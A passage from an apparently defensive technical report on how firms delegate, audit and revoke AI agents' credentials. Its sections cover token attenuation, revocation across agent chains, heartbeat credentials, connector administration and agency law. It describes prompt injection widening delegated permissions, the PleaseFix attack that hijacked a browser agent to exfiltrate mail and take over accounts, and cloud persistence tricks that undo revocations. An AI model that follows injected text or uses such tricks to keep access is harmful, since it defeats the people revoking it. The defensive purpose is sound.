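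PORTICO closes its own handles but doesn't change the underlying credential, so the firm would still need a broker to keep the payment key away from the assistant. Santos-Grueiro tested only coding tasks, but the same approach could work for refunds. The order system would open a grant when an employee assigns a dispute to the assistant and close it when the payment company confirms the refund. By Friday at 17:00, the assistant would have refund access only for disputes that were still open.

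## Controlling what the agent passes to other agents

PORTICO controls one agent's requests, but an agent can also give part of its work to another agent, along with the access the work needs. The firm's assistant did this when it created the research token and handed it to a sub-agent. The cloud provider receives a valid token with each request, but it can't tell that an employee set up the assistant, that the assistant started the sub-agent, or which files the sub-agent was supposed to read.

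### What a service needs to verify

To judge the sub-agent's request properly, the cloud provider would have to trace the delegation chain back to someone with the right to grant the access and confirm that nobody has revoked any link in it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose an extension to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. It would let a service confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

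1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token for the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and can also list the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to both ID tokens and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires or where a service can check for revocation.
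4. The agent presents the tokens to a service. The service checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches both ID tokens, and compares the request with the stated limits.

These tokens would have let the code host distinguish the assistant's changes from the employee's. However, the design may require users to sign in separately for each service, and it lets the identity provider track an agent across services. An agent could skip the sign-in and present its delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token is still current.

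Verification gets harder when the agent involves a second agent. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for figures and describes its limits in plain English. The accounting agent translates the description into an exact rule, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves the rule, and the system logs it. Because a model translates the description, the rule may contain a subtle error that a reviewer misses, and a prompt injection could make the rule broader than the user intended. If the first agent approves the rule, a person might never see it.

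Ibrahim and Li propose that the authorization system check both the agent's own identity and its current inherited authority at every request. Checking identity alone would miss a sub-agent whose authority ended when someone further up the chain lost theirs. A draft protocol submitted to the IETF in March 2026 would put a hash of the person's original instruction in each credential and count how many times agents had passed it on. An auditor could then confirm which instruction started a task, but not whether the agents followed it.

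### Narrowing a token before passing it on

Attenuation means passing on a narrower permission than one holds. With OAuth token exchange, an agent has to ask the issuer for the narrower token. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, a token format that lets the agent make the narrower token itself without contacting anyone.

A macaroon contains a random identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key. The paper's example is a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks. K is the service's secret key:

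```
s0 = HMAC(K,  random identifier)      any operation on any chunk
s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunk in 100..500")    any operation on chunks 100-500
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")     only reading chunks 100-500
```

Suppose the service gives an assistant the macaroon with signature s0. The assistant adds the chunk caveat, uses s0 as the key to compute s1, and gives a research agent the identifier, the caveat and s1. The research agent adds the second caveat in the same way and passes the result, with s2, to a helper. When the helper sends a request, the service starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s2. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

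The helper can't remove the read-only caveat, because a macaroon without it needs s1, which nobody can compute from s2. Adding a looser caveat such as "chunk in 1..900" doesn't help either, because every caveat must hold and the helper would still be limited to chunks 100 to 500.

If the firm's cloud provider accepted macaroons, the assistant could have given its sub-agent a token for one folder that expired the same afternoon. The assistant's own credential would then not have needed permission to create others. But attenuation only guarantees that a sub-agent gets no more access than the assistant had, which may still be more than the task needs.

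Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so caveats limit what a thief can do with a copy but don't necessarily stop the thief from using it. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key K. An agent that receives a macaroon from another agent therefore can't confirm that it is valid before using it in a request.

Every macaroon in the example contains the same random identifier, so the service could revoke them all by refusing that identifier. To cut off only the helper, the service needs something that distinguishes the helper's copy. One option is a caveat that requires a fresh proof from a separate revocation-checking service. However, *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) points out that a proof the checking service has already issued works until it expires.

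### What "revoke" can mean further down the chain

Suppose the firm's support agent, A, and its billing agent, B, both authorise a research agent, C, to read customer files. C in turn authorises D to translate them. An order to "revoke C's access" could mean at least three things.

| What the firm revokes | Who loses access | When this makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| The link from A to C | Nobody, because B still authorises C | The support project has ended |
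| C's own access | C, while D keeps its access | The firm is replacing C and wants the translations to continue |
| C and everything below it | C and D | An attacker controlled C and may have chosen D |

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies ways of revoking access by three choices. Propagation determines whether D loses access along with C. Dominance determines whether A's order can also remove permissions that C received from other grantors, if those grantors depend on A for their own authority. Resilience determines how lasting the order is. A can delete the permission, which lets someone grant it again later, or add a prohibition that overrides other grants. With two options for each choice, there are eight kinds of revocation. A single "revoke" button offers only one of them, so the firm has to find out which one it is.

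In IBM's System R database, users could grant rights to a table and let the recipients pass them on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out the rule that revoking a grant should leave the database as if the grant had never been made.

The order of events therefore matters. In one of their examples, user X receives the right to delete rows at time 20, passes it to Y at time 25, and receives it again from someone else at time 30. When the first grantor revokes the right at time 35, X keeps it through the later grant, but Y loses it because X would have had nothing to pass on at time 25 without the first grant.

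Timestamps also handle users who grant rights to each other. If X authorises Y and Y authorises X, each still seems to have a source of access after the original grantor revokes. The database compares the timestamps and removes both grants, because neither is based on an earlier grant that is still valid. Two agents that delegate tasks back and forth could create the same loop.

The first grantor can't predict whether Y will keep a right, because it can't inspect X's other grants. Griffiths and Wade acknowledge this as a loss of control. Cascading revocation can also remove too much access, so Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia added a non-cascading form in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997). When an employee changes jobs, for example, the firm may want to end that person's access without stopping every agent the person authorised.

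A firm may need to limit access before it knows whether to revoke anything. When monitoring software reports that an attacker may control A, the credentials of C and D are still valid. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the permissions an agent has received from those it may use at the moment. The firm could therefore restrict C and D to a sandbox while it investigates, and an alert about D could likewise restrict related work by A and C. The paper presents a design with worked examples, and the design depends on another system to detect the attack.

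### Which agents should lose access

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives an exact rule for withdrawing a single link, assuming that one valid chain is enough to authorise an agent. The agents with access are those reachable by following links from a trusted starting point, here the firm. This set is written reach(G), where G is the network of current links.

If the firm withdraws link e, the agents that still have access are reach(G \ {e}), where the backslash means "without". The agents that lose access are those in the old set but not the new one:

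T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

An agent belongs to T exactly when every chain leading to it uses e. Withdrawing e then breaks all of those chains, whereas any chain that avoided e would keep the agent reachable.

In the firm's case, the starting set is A, B, C and D. Without the link from A to C, the chain from the firm through B to C and D still works, so the set stays the same and T is empty. No agent should lose access, since the billing agent still needs C.

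Software that treats the chain as a tree would start at C and revoke everything below it, cutting off both C and D and interrupting the billing work. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation.

Under-revocation happens when the search for affected agents stops too early. Suppose B has never authorised C, and D belongs to an outside translation company. Withdrawing the link from A to C should end access for both C and D. If the firm's software can search only the firm's own records, it will revoke C but miss D, which will keep its access to the customer files.

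Withdrawing two links at once can cause another error. Suppose the firm withdraws both A's and B's links to C in the original arrangement. Withdrawing either link alone affects nobody, because the other remains. Software that calculates the two results separately and combines them will therefore revoke nobody, although C and D no longer have any chain to the firm. The software has to remove both links before it calculates who is unreachable, or remove one and use the updated network for the other.

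When a firm closes a project or revokes many links after a theft, it could realistically make the mistake of checking each link separately and combining the results. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 groups of two to four links in randomly generated networks, and this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

Unlike the System R rule, VERA's rule also ignores the order of events. Under VERA, Y would keep the right to delete rows, since a chain still runs through the later grant to X. That is less disruptive for agents in the middle of a job, but whoever made the later grant may never have meant Y to benefit from it.

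### VERA's tests and limits

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one authoriser. In 8 of them, agents from different organisations shared another agent.

They then withdrew links one at a time. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another authoriser. VERA preserved the agent every time, while a tree cascade revoked it every time. Over all 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49%, and in all 880 cases where the affected agents spanned more than one organisation, it missed some of them.

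The perfect score follows from the definition of the rule, so the simpler methods' failure rate is more informative. That rate depends on the workflows, which the researchers wrote themselves. Repeating a workflow 20 times tests the software's stability but doesn't add evidence about how common sharing is. The researchers also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 outside LangGraph applications. Of these graphs, 31 had a step with more than one predecessor, which suggests that sharing is common. But 29 of the 47 contained loops, and VERA needs each pass through a loop recorded as a separate event.

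VERA lets another organisation check a revocation without seeing the whole network. The organisation that grants a link signs it, and the recipient's organisation signs a complete list of the links it has accepted. The party announcing the revocation supplies an intact chain for every agent that keeps access and the signed list of incoming links for every agent that loses it. This prevents the announcer from cutting off an agent by hiding a link that still gives it access. The software rejected all 260 attempts to omit a link and all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers. VERA can't protect against an organisation that signs a false list.

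VERA's formula gives the wrong answer when an agent needs several approvals. If C may issue large refunds only while both A and B authorise it, withdrawing A's link should stop C at once. The formula would leave C active because the chain through B remains. A policy requiring two approvals out of three would need another formula.

VERA also relies on other software to deliver revocations. As with OAuth tokens, a service may keep accepting requests until it receives the revocation and any stored answer expires. Work that C queued before the revocation is a separate problem.

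### The history a system has to keep

A system can apply VERA's rule only if it has a record of every link, and a list of who has access now doesn't contain that information. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two versions of the same organisation. In the first, the organisation authorises Agent 1, which authorises Agent 2 to export data. In the second, the organisation has also authorised Agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both versions, and even a list of who can reach whom through the chain is identical. But when the organisation revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 must stop exporting in the first version and may continue in the second.

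Without revocation, the system would need only one yes-or-no entry per agent, or about 100 bits for 100 agents and one permission. With revocation, Choi and colleagues prove that it may need an entry for every possible link, which comes to about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. That is easy to store, but it is harder to make sure that some system records every link and keeps it. An agent that shortens its notes to "Agent 2 may export data" loses the record of who authorised Agent 2, which is needed if that authorisation is later revoked. Allowing only one authoriser per agent would simplify the record, but would rule out shared agents like C.

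The researchers also tested whether language models could decide such cases. They paired situations with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right. Four open-weight models each solved at most 2 of 16 pairs from a short extract of the event record. When the models also received a trusted system's decision, they each solved 15 or 16. A short extract can omit the grant that decides the case, so missing information probably explains much of the failure. But in other tests, models answered incorrectly even from records that contained enough information, so ordinary software should keep the record and make the decision.

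### Credentials that stop working unless renewed

Deochake makes sub-agents' credentials depend on a regular signal from the parent agent, called a heartbeat. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the credentials become useless, so no one has to send the sub-agents a revocation.

1. The parent creates a key for the sub-agent and issues a credential tied to the parent's own key.
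2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current time period.
3. When the sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat came from the right parent, and rejects it if it is more than 30 seconds old.

The service needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key and a clock. The revocation window W has a fixed upper limit:

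W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_max is the greatest age the service accepts, Δh is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With the settings above and a one-second clock difference, access ends within 41 seconds.

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds and calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a token that lasts an hour. The limit is only 7.5 times shorter than the lifetime of a five-minute token. A service that checks every token with its issuer can react even faster, but only while it can reach the issuer, so heartbeats are most useful when that connection fails.

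In a heartbeat test with five GPT-4o-mini agents and a window shorter than the default 40 seconds, the agents made 48 more tool calls in the 11.9 seconds after their parent stopped, and none after that. At that rate, the default window would allow about 160 calls, or about 160 refunds if each call issues one. With OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. In a four-level hierarchy, stopping the top agent cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds.

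Revoking a single sub-agent is less reliable. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent while still sending them to the others. But all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so a hijacked one could get a fresh heartbeat from a sibling. The scheme also fails if an attacker steals the parent's signing key and produces new heartbeats. The operator then has to contact every service to withdraw the key, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware.

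Systems that use heartbeats still need a record of who authorised whom. Deochake assumes each agent has one parent, so C would presumably need separate credentials from A and B. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats heartbeats as one possible way to cut off a branch of agents, with systems such as VERA supplying evidence about the links between them.

### Fast expiry and outages

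A service can't distinguish a parent that the operator has stopped from one whose heartbeats aren't arriving, so it refuses requests from the parent's sub-agents in both cases. In Deochake's simulation, where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services that accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A 10-second limit ended access sooner after a shutdown but raised wrong refusals to 1.11%.

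Those figures are based on the assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. In an outage they are all lost at once, and every sub-agent stops within about 40 seconds. Deochake accepts that this is too disruptive for critical work and suggests three remedies. The parent can sign heartbeats in advance, but an hour's supply would also let sub-agents work for up to an hour after the operator stops the parent. Services can allow a grace period, but a period of six extra heartbeats would extend the window from 40 seconds to 100. Sending each heartbeat by two routes doesn't lengthen the window, but it helps only if one route stays up.

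How quickly a sub-agent should stop after its access is revoked depends on what it does. One that issues refunds should stop quickly, because fraudulent refunds cost money while late ones are only an inconvenience. One that summarises files can keep running for several minutes. For an agent that controls equipment, a sudden stop may be more dangerous than a few minutes of outdated authority, so it needs a safe state to fall back on.

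VERA and heartbeats both require services to run new checks, and a small firm can't make its mail provider or payment company do that. It can get a similar result by sending its sub-agents' requests through its own broker. The broker would record who authorised each agent and apply VERA's rule whenever someone withdraws a link. Every request passes through the broker, so a revocation would take effect at the next request without a heartbeat. If the broker failed, all the agents would stop, so the firm would have to decide beforehand which of them, if any, should have another way to reach the services.

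## Who can audit the access and who can revoke it

With its own broker, the firm could see which agent made a request and refuse the next one. Other arrangements split those powers among several parties, and the one that notices a problem may be unable to stop it. There are three powers to compare:

- **List**: the party can see that the access exists.
- **Attribute**: the party can pick out this agent's requests from everyone else's.
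- **Revoke**: the party can make the service refuse the agent's next request.

The table assumes that an employee (the principal) uses an assistant hosted by another company (the operator). The static key comes from the employee's personal login at a service, and the OAuth grant gives access to a mailbox that the employer manages. The employer's administrator runs the broker and can disable the capability's forwarder. In the chain, the assistant has passed some of its access to another company's agent.

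| Arrangement | Issuer | Principal | Operator | Employer's administrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static key held by the agent | List, revoke | List, revoke | List | None | List |
| OAuth grant | List, attribute, revoke | List, revoke | List, revoke | List, revoke; attribute on some plans | List, revoke |
| Brokered secret | List; revoke for all agents at once | None | List | List, attribute, revoke | List |
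| Capability | Revoke for all holders at once | None | List | Attribute to the forwarder, revoke | List; revoke what it passed on |
| Multi-agent chain | Revoke what it issued | Revoke the first link | List its own agents' links | List and revoke the first link | List what it passed on |

The administrator has no control over the static key, even if it gives access to the company's code, because the issuer regards the employee as the account's owner. The operator can find the key in its storage and delete that copy, but usually can't revoke the key. After a break-in, a hosting company might therefore have to ask every customer to revoke their keys.

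An agent that holds an OAuth token can often revoke its own access. Google's revocation request, for example, needs only the token. This is useful for a planned shutdown but unreliable if the agent has been hijacked.

When several agents use one key through a broker, the payment company that issued the key can't tell which one made a request. Only the broker's records show that. Nobody can trace requests through a whole chain of agents, because each company sees only its own part. Signed delegation records like those of South and colleagues or VERA could make this tracing possible if services checked them.

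The issuer can revoke access in every row, even if the principal wants the agent to continue. A platform may have good reasons to refuse automated users, such as server load or fraud detection, but it may also want to protect its advertising. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model to compare rules for who has the final say. In their model, a platform veto discourages users and developers from investing in agents, while an unconditional right for users leaves other people to bear some of the security costs. They favour certification, under which a platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if it met standards such as revocability and auditability. Their simulations illustrate the argument with chosen values, not data from real platforms. Without such a rule, a firm that depends on an agent needs a plan in case the platform blocks it.

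### What the three logs show about one refund

Suppose the firm's payment account shows a €40 refund for order 4471 on Thursday at 14:05. An auditor checks the payment company's log, the broker's log and the agent's transcript to find out who made it. The table shows what each record might contain, depending on how the refund happened.

| Who made the refund | Payment company's log | Broker's log | Agent's transcript |
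|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, in the payment dashboard | Employee's login | No entry | No entry |
| Browser agent, in the employee's open session | Employee's login | No entry | The page it read and the button it clicked |
| Billing script, with the shared key | Shared key | No entry | No entry |
| Assistant, with the shared key | Shared key | No entry | The customer's email, the request and the reply |
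| Assistant, through a broker with a separate key | Broker's key | Assistant's ID, order, amount and any approval | The customer's email, the request and the reply |

The payment company can't tell the first two cases apart. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a browser agent has no credentials of its own and works inside sessions the user has already opened. At the 2026 Black Hat conference, researchers presented PleaseFix, a class of vulnerabilities affecting five browsers with built-in agents. In an attack on Claude in Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox let the attacker extract the user's Gmail, share their Google Drive and take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Services that recorded only the login would have attributed those actions to the user.

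A network address might distinguish the billing script's refunds from the assistant's if the two run on different machines, but not if the employee installed both on the same server.

The broker's log identifies the assistant, but it covers only requests that pass through the broker. If the payment company records a refund under the broker's key and the broker has no matching entry, someone may have copied the key and used it elsewhere. The auditor has to compare the two logs to notice this, which is easier if the broker gives each request an ID and includes it in a field that the payment company records.

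Only the transcript shows the email that led to the refund. But even an unaltered transcript can be wrong about the result. Suppose the payment company makes the refund, but the connection fails before the assistant receives the reply. The assistant records an error and tries again. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. The transcript would then show one failed refund and one successful one, although the payment company may have made both, for a total of €80.

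Giving an agent its own account keeps its actions from appearing under an employee's name, but the log may leave out who gave the order. Tenable, a security company, describes this problem in a version of Claude that a team shares in Slack. The agent's permissions come from the channel and aren't tied to what the requester may do in the connected service. If an administrator attaches access to a public channel, anyone who joins can use it. An auditor would need the Slack conversation to find out who asked for an action.

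The agent's identity may also change. Anthropic says each of these Slack agents has an ID when it connects to Google Cloud, but Claude's administrator settings don't show it, so an administrator has to find it in Google's audit log after the agent first connects. If someone deletes and recreates the Slack channel, the new agent has a new ID, and the administrator has to update any rules that name the old one. An auditor therefore needs a record of which ID belonged to which channel, and when.

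### The stolen Claude sessions and what Google administrators can do

The division between personal and company control became a practical problem in August 2026. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reports that malware had copied session cookies from users' browsers, which let thieves get past two-factor authentication. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It told them to remove the malware before changing passwords, because signing them out had ended the stolen sessions but had not removed the malware.

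Someone with a stolen Claude session might also reach the services connected to it. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search, read and send Gmail, change calendar events and share files from Google Drive. By default, it asks for approval before sending mail or sharing a file, but a thief using the victim's session could presumably give that approval without a copy of the Google token. The steps Zorz reports don't include revoking these connections.

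Google's documentation shows that administrators can see and revoke linked Google grants on accounts their company manages, although some coverage of the thefts said they might not be able to. According to the documentation, administrators can open a list of apps that have accessed the company's data, with the number of users and the requested scopes. New apps typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear.

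Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log that shows when a user granted or revoked an app's access, and for which scopes. On certain Enterprise, Education and Cloud Identity plans, the log also records individual requests, including the method the app called and the size of the reply. A company on a cheaper plan may see that an employee connected Claude but not how often Claude opened the employee's mailbox.

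Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* shows that the log entry for a request records the app, the method and the user the app acted for. An auditor can use this to tell Claude's requests from an employee reading mail in a browser, but not to tell the employee's use of Claude from a thief's, because both reach Gmail through the same app and grant. Google has added a field for actions by an AI agent and another for user approval. So far, it can identify the agent's product only for flows built in its own Workspace Studio, with support for others planned, so an entry without an agent label may still record an agent's action.

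Administrators have several ways to end the access:

- **Delete one user's tokens.** Through Google's programming interface, an administrator can list the apps a user has approved (Google's *REST Resource* describes the command) and delete all of that user's tokens for one of them, using the command in Google's *Method*. The same user can then approve the app again, as 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns.
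- **Block the app.** This prevents the app from getting any Google data, either across the company or for a chosen group of users.
- **Restrict a whole service, such as Gmail.** Google then revokes the tokens of every app that the administrator hasn't trusted, which could break other tools that employees rely on.

The effects of revoking or blocking access can take time to appear. Anthropic advises waiting about 15 minutes for a change in Google's policy to take effect. Google may take 48 hours to update its list of apps after a revocation, so the list is a poor test of whether access has ended. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes a log of the policies that affected an app's access, which can help an administrator confirm that a block is working.

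Google lets employees connect any third-party app by default, so an administrator who has never changed that setting will learn of a connection only afterwards. If the mailbox is a company Google account, the small firm's manager could still find the assistant's access to the employee's mail and delete its tokens without the employee's login.

Administrators do have a blind spot, as the coverage said, but it is mostly on Claude's side of the connection. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* found that an employee can, by accident or on purpose, connect company data to a personal Claude account through a connector the company has approved. Approving the connector doesn't determine which Claude account uses it. Bold Security sells security software, but the finding is consistent with Google's settings, which apply to an app and a group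 of users and don't let administrators choose between the company's Claude account and an employee's own.

| Claude account | Google account | Who in the company can cut the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Company | The Claude organisation's owner or the Google administrator |
| Personal | Company | The Google administrator |
| Company | Personal | The Claude organisation's owner |
| Personal | Personal | Nobody; the employee has to do it |

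Cutting the connection doesn't delete what Claude has already read. Anthropic stores that material with the chat, and a user removes it by deleting the chat. If the chat is in a former employee's personal account, the company has to ask the employee to delete it.

These controls may soon change. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported that Google announced new limits on AI assistants' access to Gmail and its other office apps two days before Thanksgiving 2026. Business customers and developers objected that the change could make agents that use this data harder to build. A company should check the new rules before relying on today's settings.

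### Duties in NIST's guidance

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, gives most of the duties to audit and revoke access to the organisation that runs the systems. When an employee leaves, the organisation should disable that person's access within a period it has set in advance and revoke their credentials. When someone leaves a group that shares an account, it should change the shared password or key. Its audit records should show what happened, when and where, with what result, and who or what was involved. US federal agencies must follow the catalogue, while private firms can choose to.

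Under those controls, the small firm should have dealt with the code-host token and the shared payment key when the employee left. The research token is harder to find because a search for credentials in the employee's name would miss it. The firm could solve this by giving each agent a named owner who is responsible for every credential the agent creates.

NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents in February 2026. Among other questions, the centre asked how organisations can link an agent's actions to the human who authorised them, and how they can keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. It invited comments on a possible project but assigned no new duties, so firms that want a rule now still have to write their own.

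### Outsiders who relied on the agent

When a firm revokes an assistant's credential, customers, suppliers and other companies' agents aren't automatically notified that the assistant no longer acts for the firm, and the law may protect people who didn't know.

In agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has permission, based on something the principal said or did. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission.

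In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), a shop owner employed a manager who regularly ordered jewellery from a supplier, and the owner paid the bills. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The court held the owner liable because the owner's earlier payments had given the supplier reason to trust the orders, and nobody had told the supplier that the manager had left.

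An AI agent could put the firm in a similar position. Suppose the assistant has ordered packaging from the same supplier every week since spring, and the firm has always paid. On Friday, the firm revokes the assistant's mail grant. On Saturday, a sub-agent with its own mail account places the usual order. The supplier could argue that the firm's past payments made the order look genuine. A supplier that had never dealt with the firm would have a weaker case, because the firm had done nothing to make it trust the assistant. A supplier would also have a weaker case if a thief placed the order through a stolen session, unless the firm's own conduct had made the thief's messages believable.

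A court might not apply the rule this way. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person, and its comments treat a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so apparent authority would extend to AI agents only by analogy. The best argument for the analogy is that the firm chose to use the assistant and can easily warn suppliers, whereas a supplier can't see the firm's list of revoked tokens. But the supplier's reliance looks less reasonable if its software could have checked the assistant's credential before accepting the order and didn't.

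*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases about responsibility for what software does. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not the software, and neither case addressed what happens after a principal revokes an AI agent's access.

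Blycha and colleagues argue that technical credentials can't settle these questions, because a protocol can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether someone validly granted the authority. They propose registering each agent as a legal object linked to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks when the agent acts. If the packaging supplier checked such a register before every order, the firm could announce a revocation in one place. This would work only if outsiders used the register and the firm kept it current, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

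Until something like that exists, the firm has to tell people directly. The mailbox and payment records show who dealt with the assistant, including suppliers that its transcript may omit. The notice should give the date the assistant's authority ended, name any sub-agents that also lost theirs, and identify who can now place orders. A person should send it from an account the assistant has never been able to use, so recipients have a reason to believe it.

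## Revoking access in the right order

The notice to suppliers gives the date the assistant's authority ended, so the firm also has to end the assistant's access by revoking five credentials at four issuers. The order matters because anyone who controls a credential that still works may be able to replace the ones already revoked.

1. Stop the agent from obtaining or creating credentials. Disconnect its machine from the network and remove its permission to create keys. Otherwise, the agent may replace credentials as fast as the manager revokes them.
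2. Revoke the grants and keys at each issuer, starting with any that can create others. After those, revoke the ones that could do the most harm.
3. End live sessions. A session can continue after the password or key that opened it stops working.
4. Revoke the credentials that the agent derived from those in step 2. They often have their own expiry times and can outlive the original.
5. Replace the credentials that other programs need, and install the new ones only on clean machines.
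6. Test that each service refuses the old credential, because a confirmation message may appear long before the service's servers act on it.

### Credentials that can create others

Suppose the manager revokes the research token at 17:05 and the cloud API key ten minutes later. An attacker who controls the assistant could use the cloud key at 17:10 to create a second research token that wouldn't be in the manager's inventory. If the manager starts with the cloud key, nobody can create a replacement once the provider stops accepting that key.

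The holder of a powerful credential can also use it to cancel its revocation. Agavriloae found in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, shows a change in permissions at once but takes about four seconds to enforce it. In the article's example, a defender adds a rule that denies every action to a user called bob. The attacker, who has bob's key, runs a script that checks for new rules every second and deletes this one before AWS enforces it, so the attacker keeps full access.

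Leon cited this research as evidence that a deleted AWS key could still create new keys. According to Agavriloae, AWS has since blocked this, but the trick with the deny rule still worked when the article was written. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* repeated that trick with a similar result. Kabinet also disabled a Google service account that had owner permissions, and the account re-enabled itself within about five seconds.

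The defender therefore needs a block that the stolen credential can't remove. On AWS, this can be a service control policy, a rule that applies to a whole organisation's accounts. Agavriloae recommends using one to block every action by the compromised user before deleting any keys. A small firm without such a policy should at least work from an administrator account that the agent could never use, and check a minute later that the change is still in place.

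### Sessions and tokens that outlive a key

Disabling an account first can make a live session harder to end. AWS's *Revoke user access* covers staff who log in through a central portal. The administrator adds the user to a deny rule, removes the user's access assignments, deletes the live session and then disables the account. If the administrator disables the account first, someone in a live session can still take on new roles, which are sets of permissions that AWS grants temporarily. The administrator also can't end the session from the console without re-enabling the account. The small firm's manager disabled the employee's login first, so the manager should check each service for open sessions.

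The deny rule has to stay in place for at least 12 hours. Role sessions that were open when the administrator added it would otherwise get their permissions back.

Temporary AWS credentials, a common kind of derived credential, last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke them before they expire. But AWS checks their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless by removing those permissions.

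*Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes AWS's option to revoke a role's sessions, which adds a rule denying access to anyone who assumed the role before a certain moment. Every program using the role loses access but can regain it by assuming the role again. The agent can do the same unless the administrator has already removed its right to assume the role.

CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intruders who used a stolen key to open a derived session, which kept its permissions after the victim deactivated the key. CrowdStrike advises attaching a deny-all rule to the user in addition to deactivating the key.

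Google's service accounts have a similar gap. A deleted key stops working within seconds, but an access token the agent has already obtained with that key normally works for up to 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours if the firm has extended the limit. Google Cloud says nobody can revoke the token. It tells administrators to disable the whole service account, or block it with a deny rule, and wait at least 60 minutes before restoring its access. It also tells them to check whether anyone created new keys, user accounts or SSH keys during the incident.

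### Keeping new keys off compromised machines

Google Cloud generally recommends creating the new credential and installing it wherever programs need it before revoking the old one. This avoids an outage, but it gives anyone who stole the old credential more time to use it, and they may steal the new one as well. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who still has access to a developer's computer can copy tokens again after the developer logs back in.

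The developers of Trivy, an open-source security scanner, were slow to replace all their credentials after an attack. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the project's build system. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua contained that attack within hours, but the attackers regained access by March 22 and published two more malicious versions.

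Mondoo, another security company, reports that the March 1 replacement took a few days and that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets, though nobody has shown that they did. A firm that suspects theft should still revoke every old credential before it issues new ones, even though this causes an outage.

Cleaning the machine isn't enough either. In *Miasma worm, Part 2*, the software developer Florescu (2026) describes rebuilding two computers from scratch in mid-May. On June 3, an attacker used a GitHub token created in January to put malware in Florescu's repositories. GitHub's support staff confirmed from their logs which token the attacker had used. The stolen token still worked because the rebuild had erased Florescu's copy without revoking the token at GitHub.

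Revoking a shared credential stops everything that uses it. GitHub warns that automated processes will break and that the owner can't restore a deleted credential, so the manager should first list the programs that depend on each one. Where an issuer lets the owner disable a key before deleting it, as Google does for service account keys, disabling it first reveals any program missing from the list.

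### Malware that reacts to revocation

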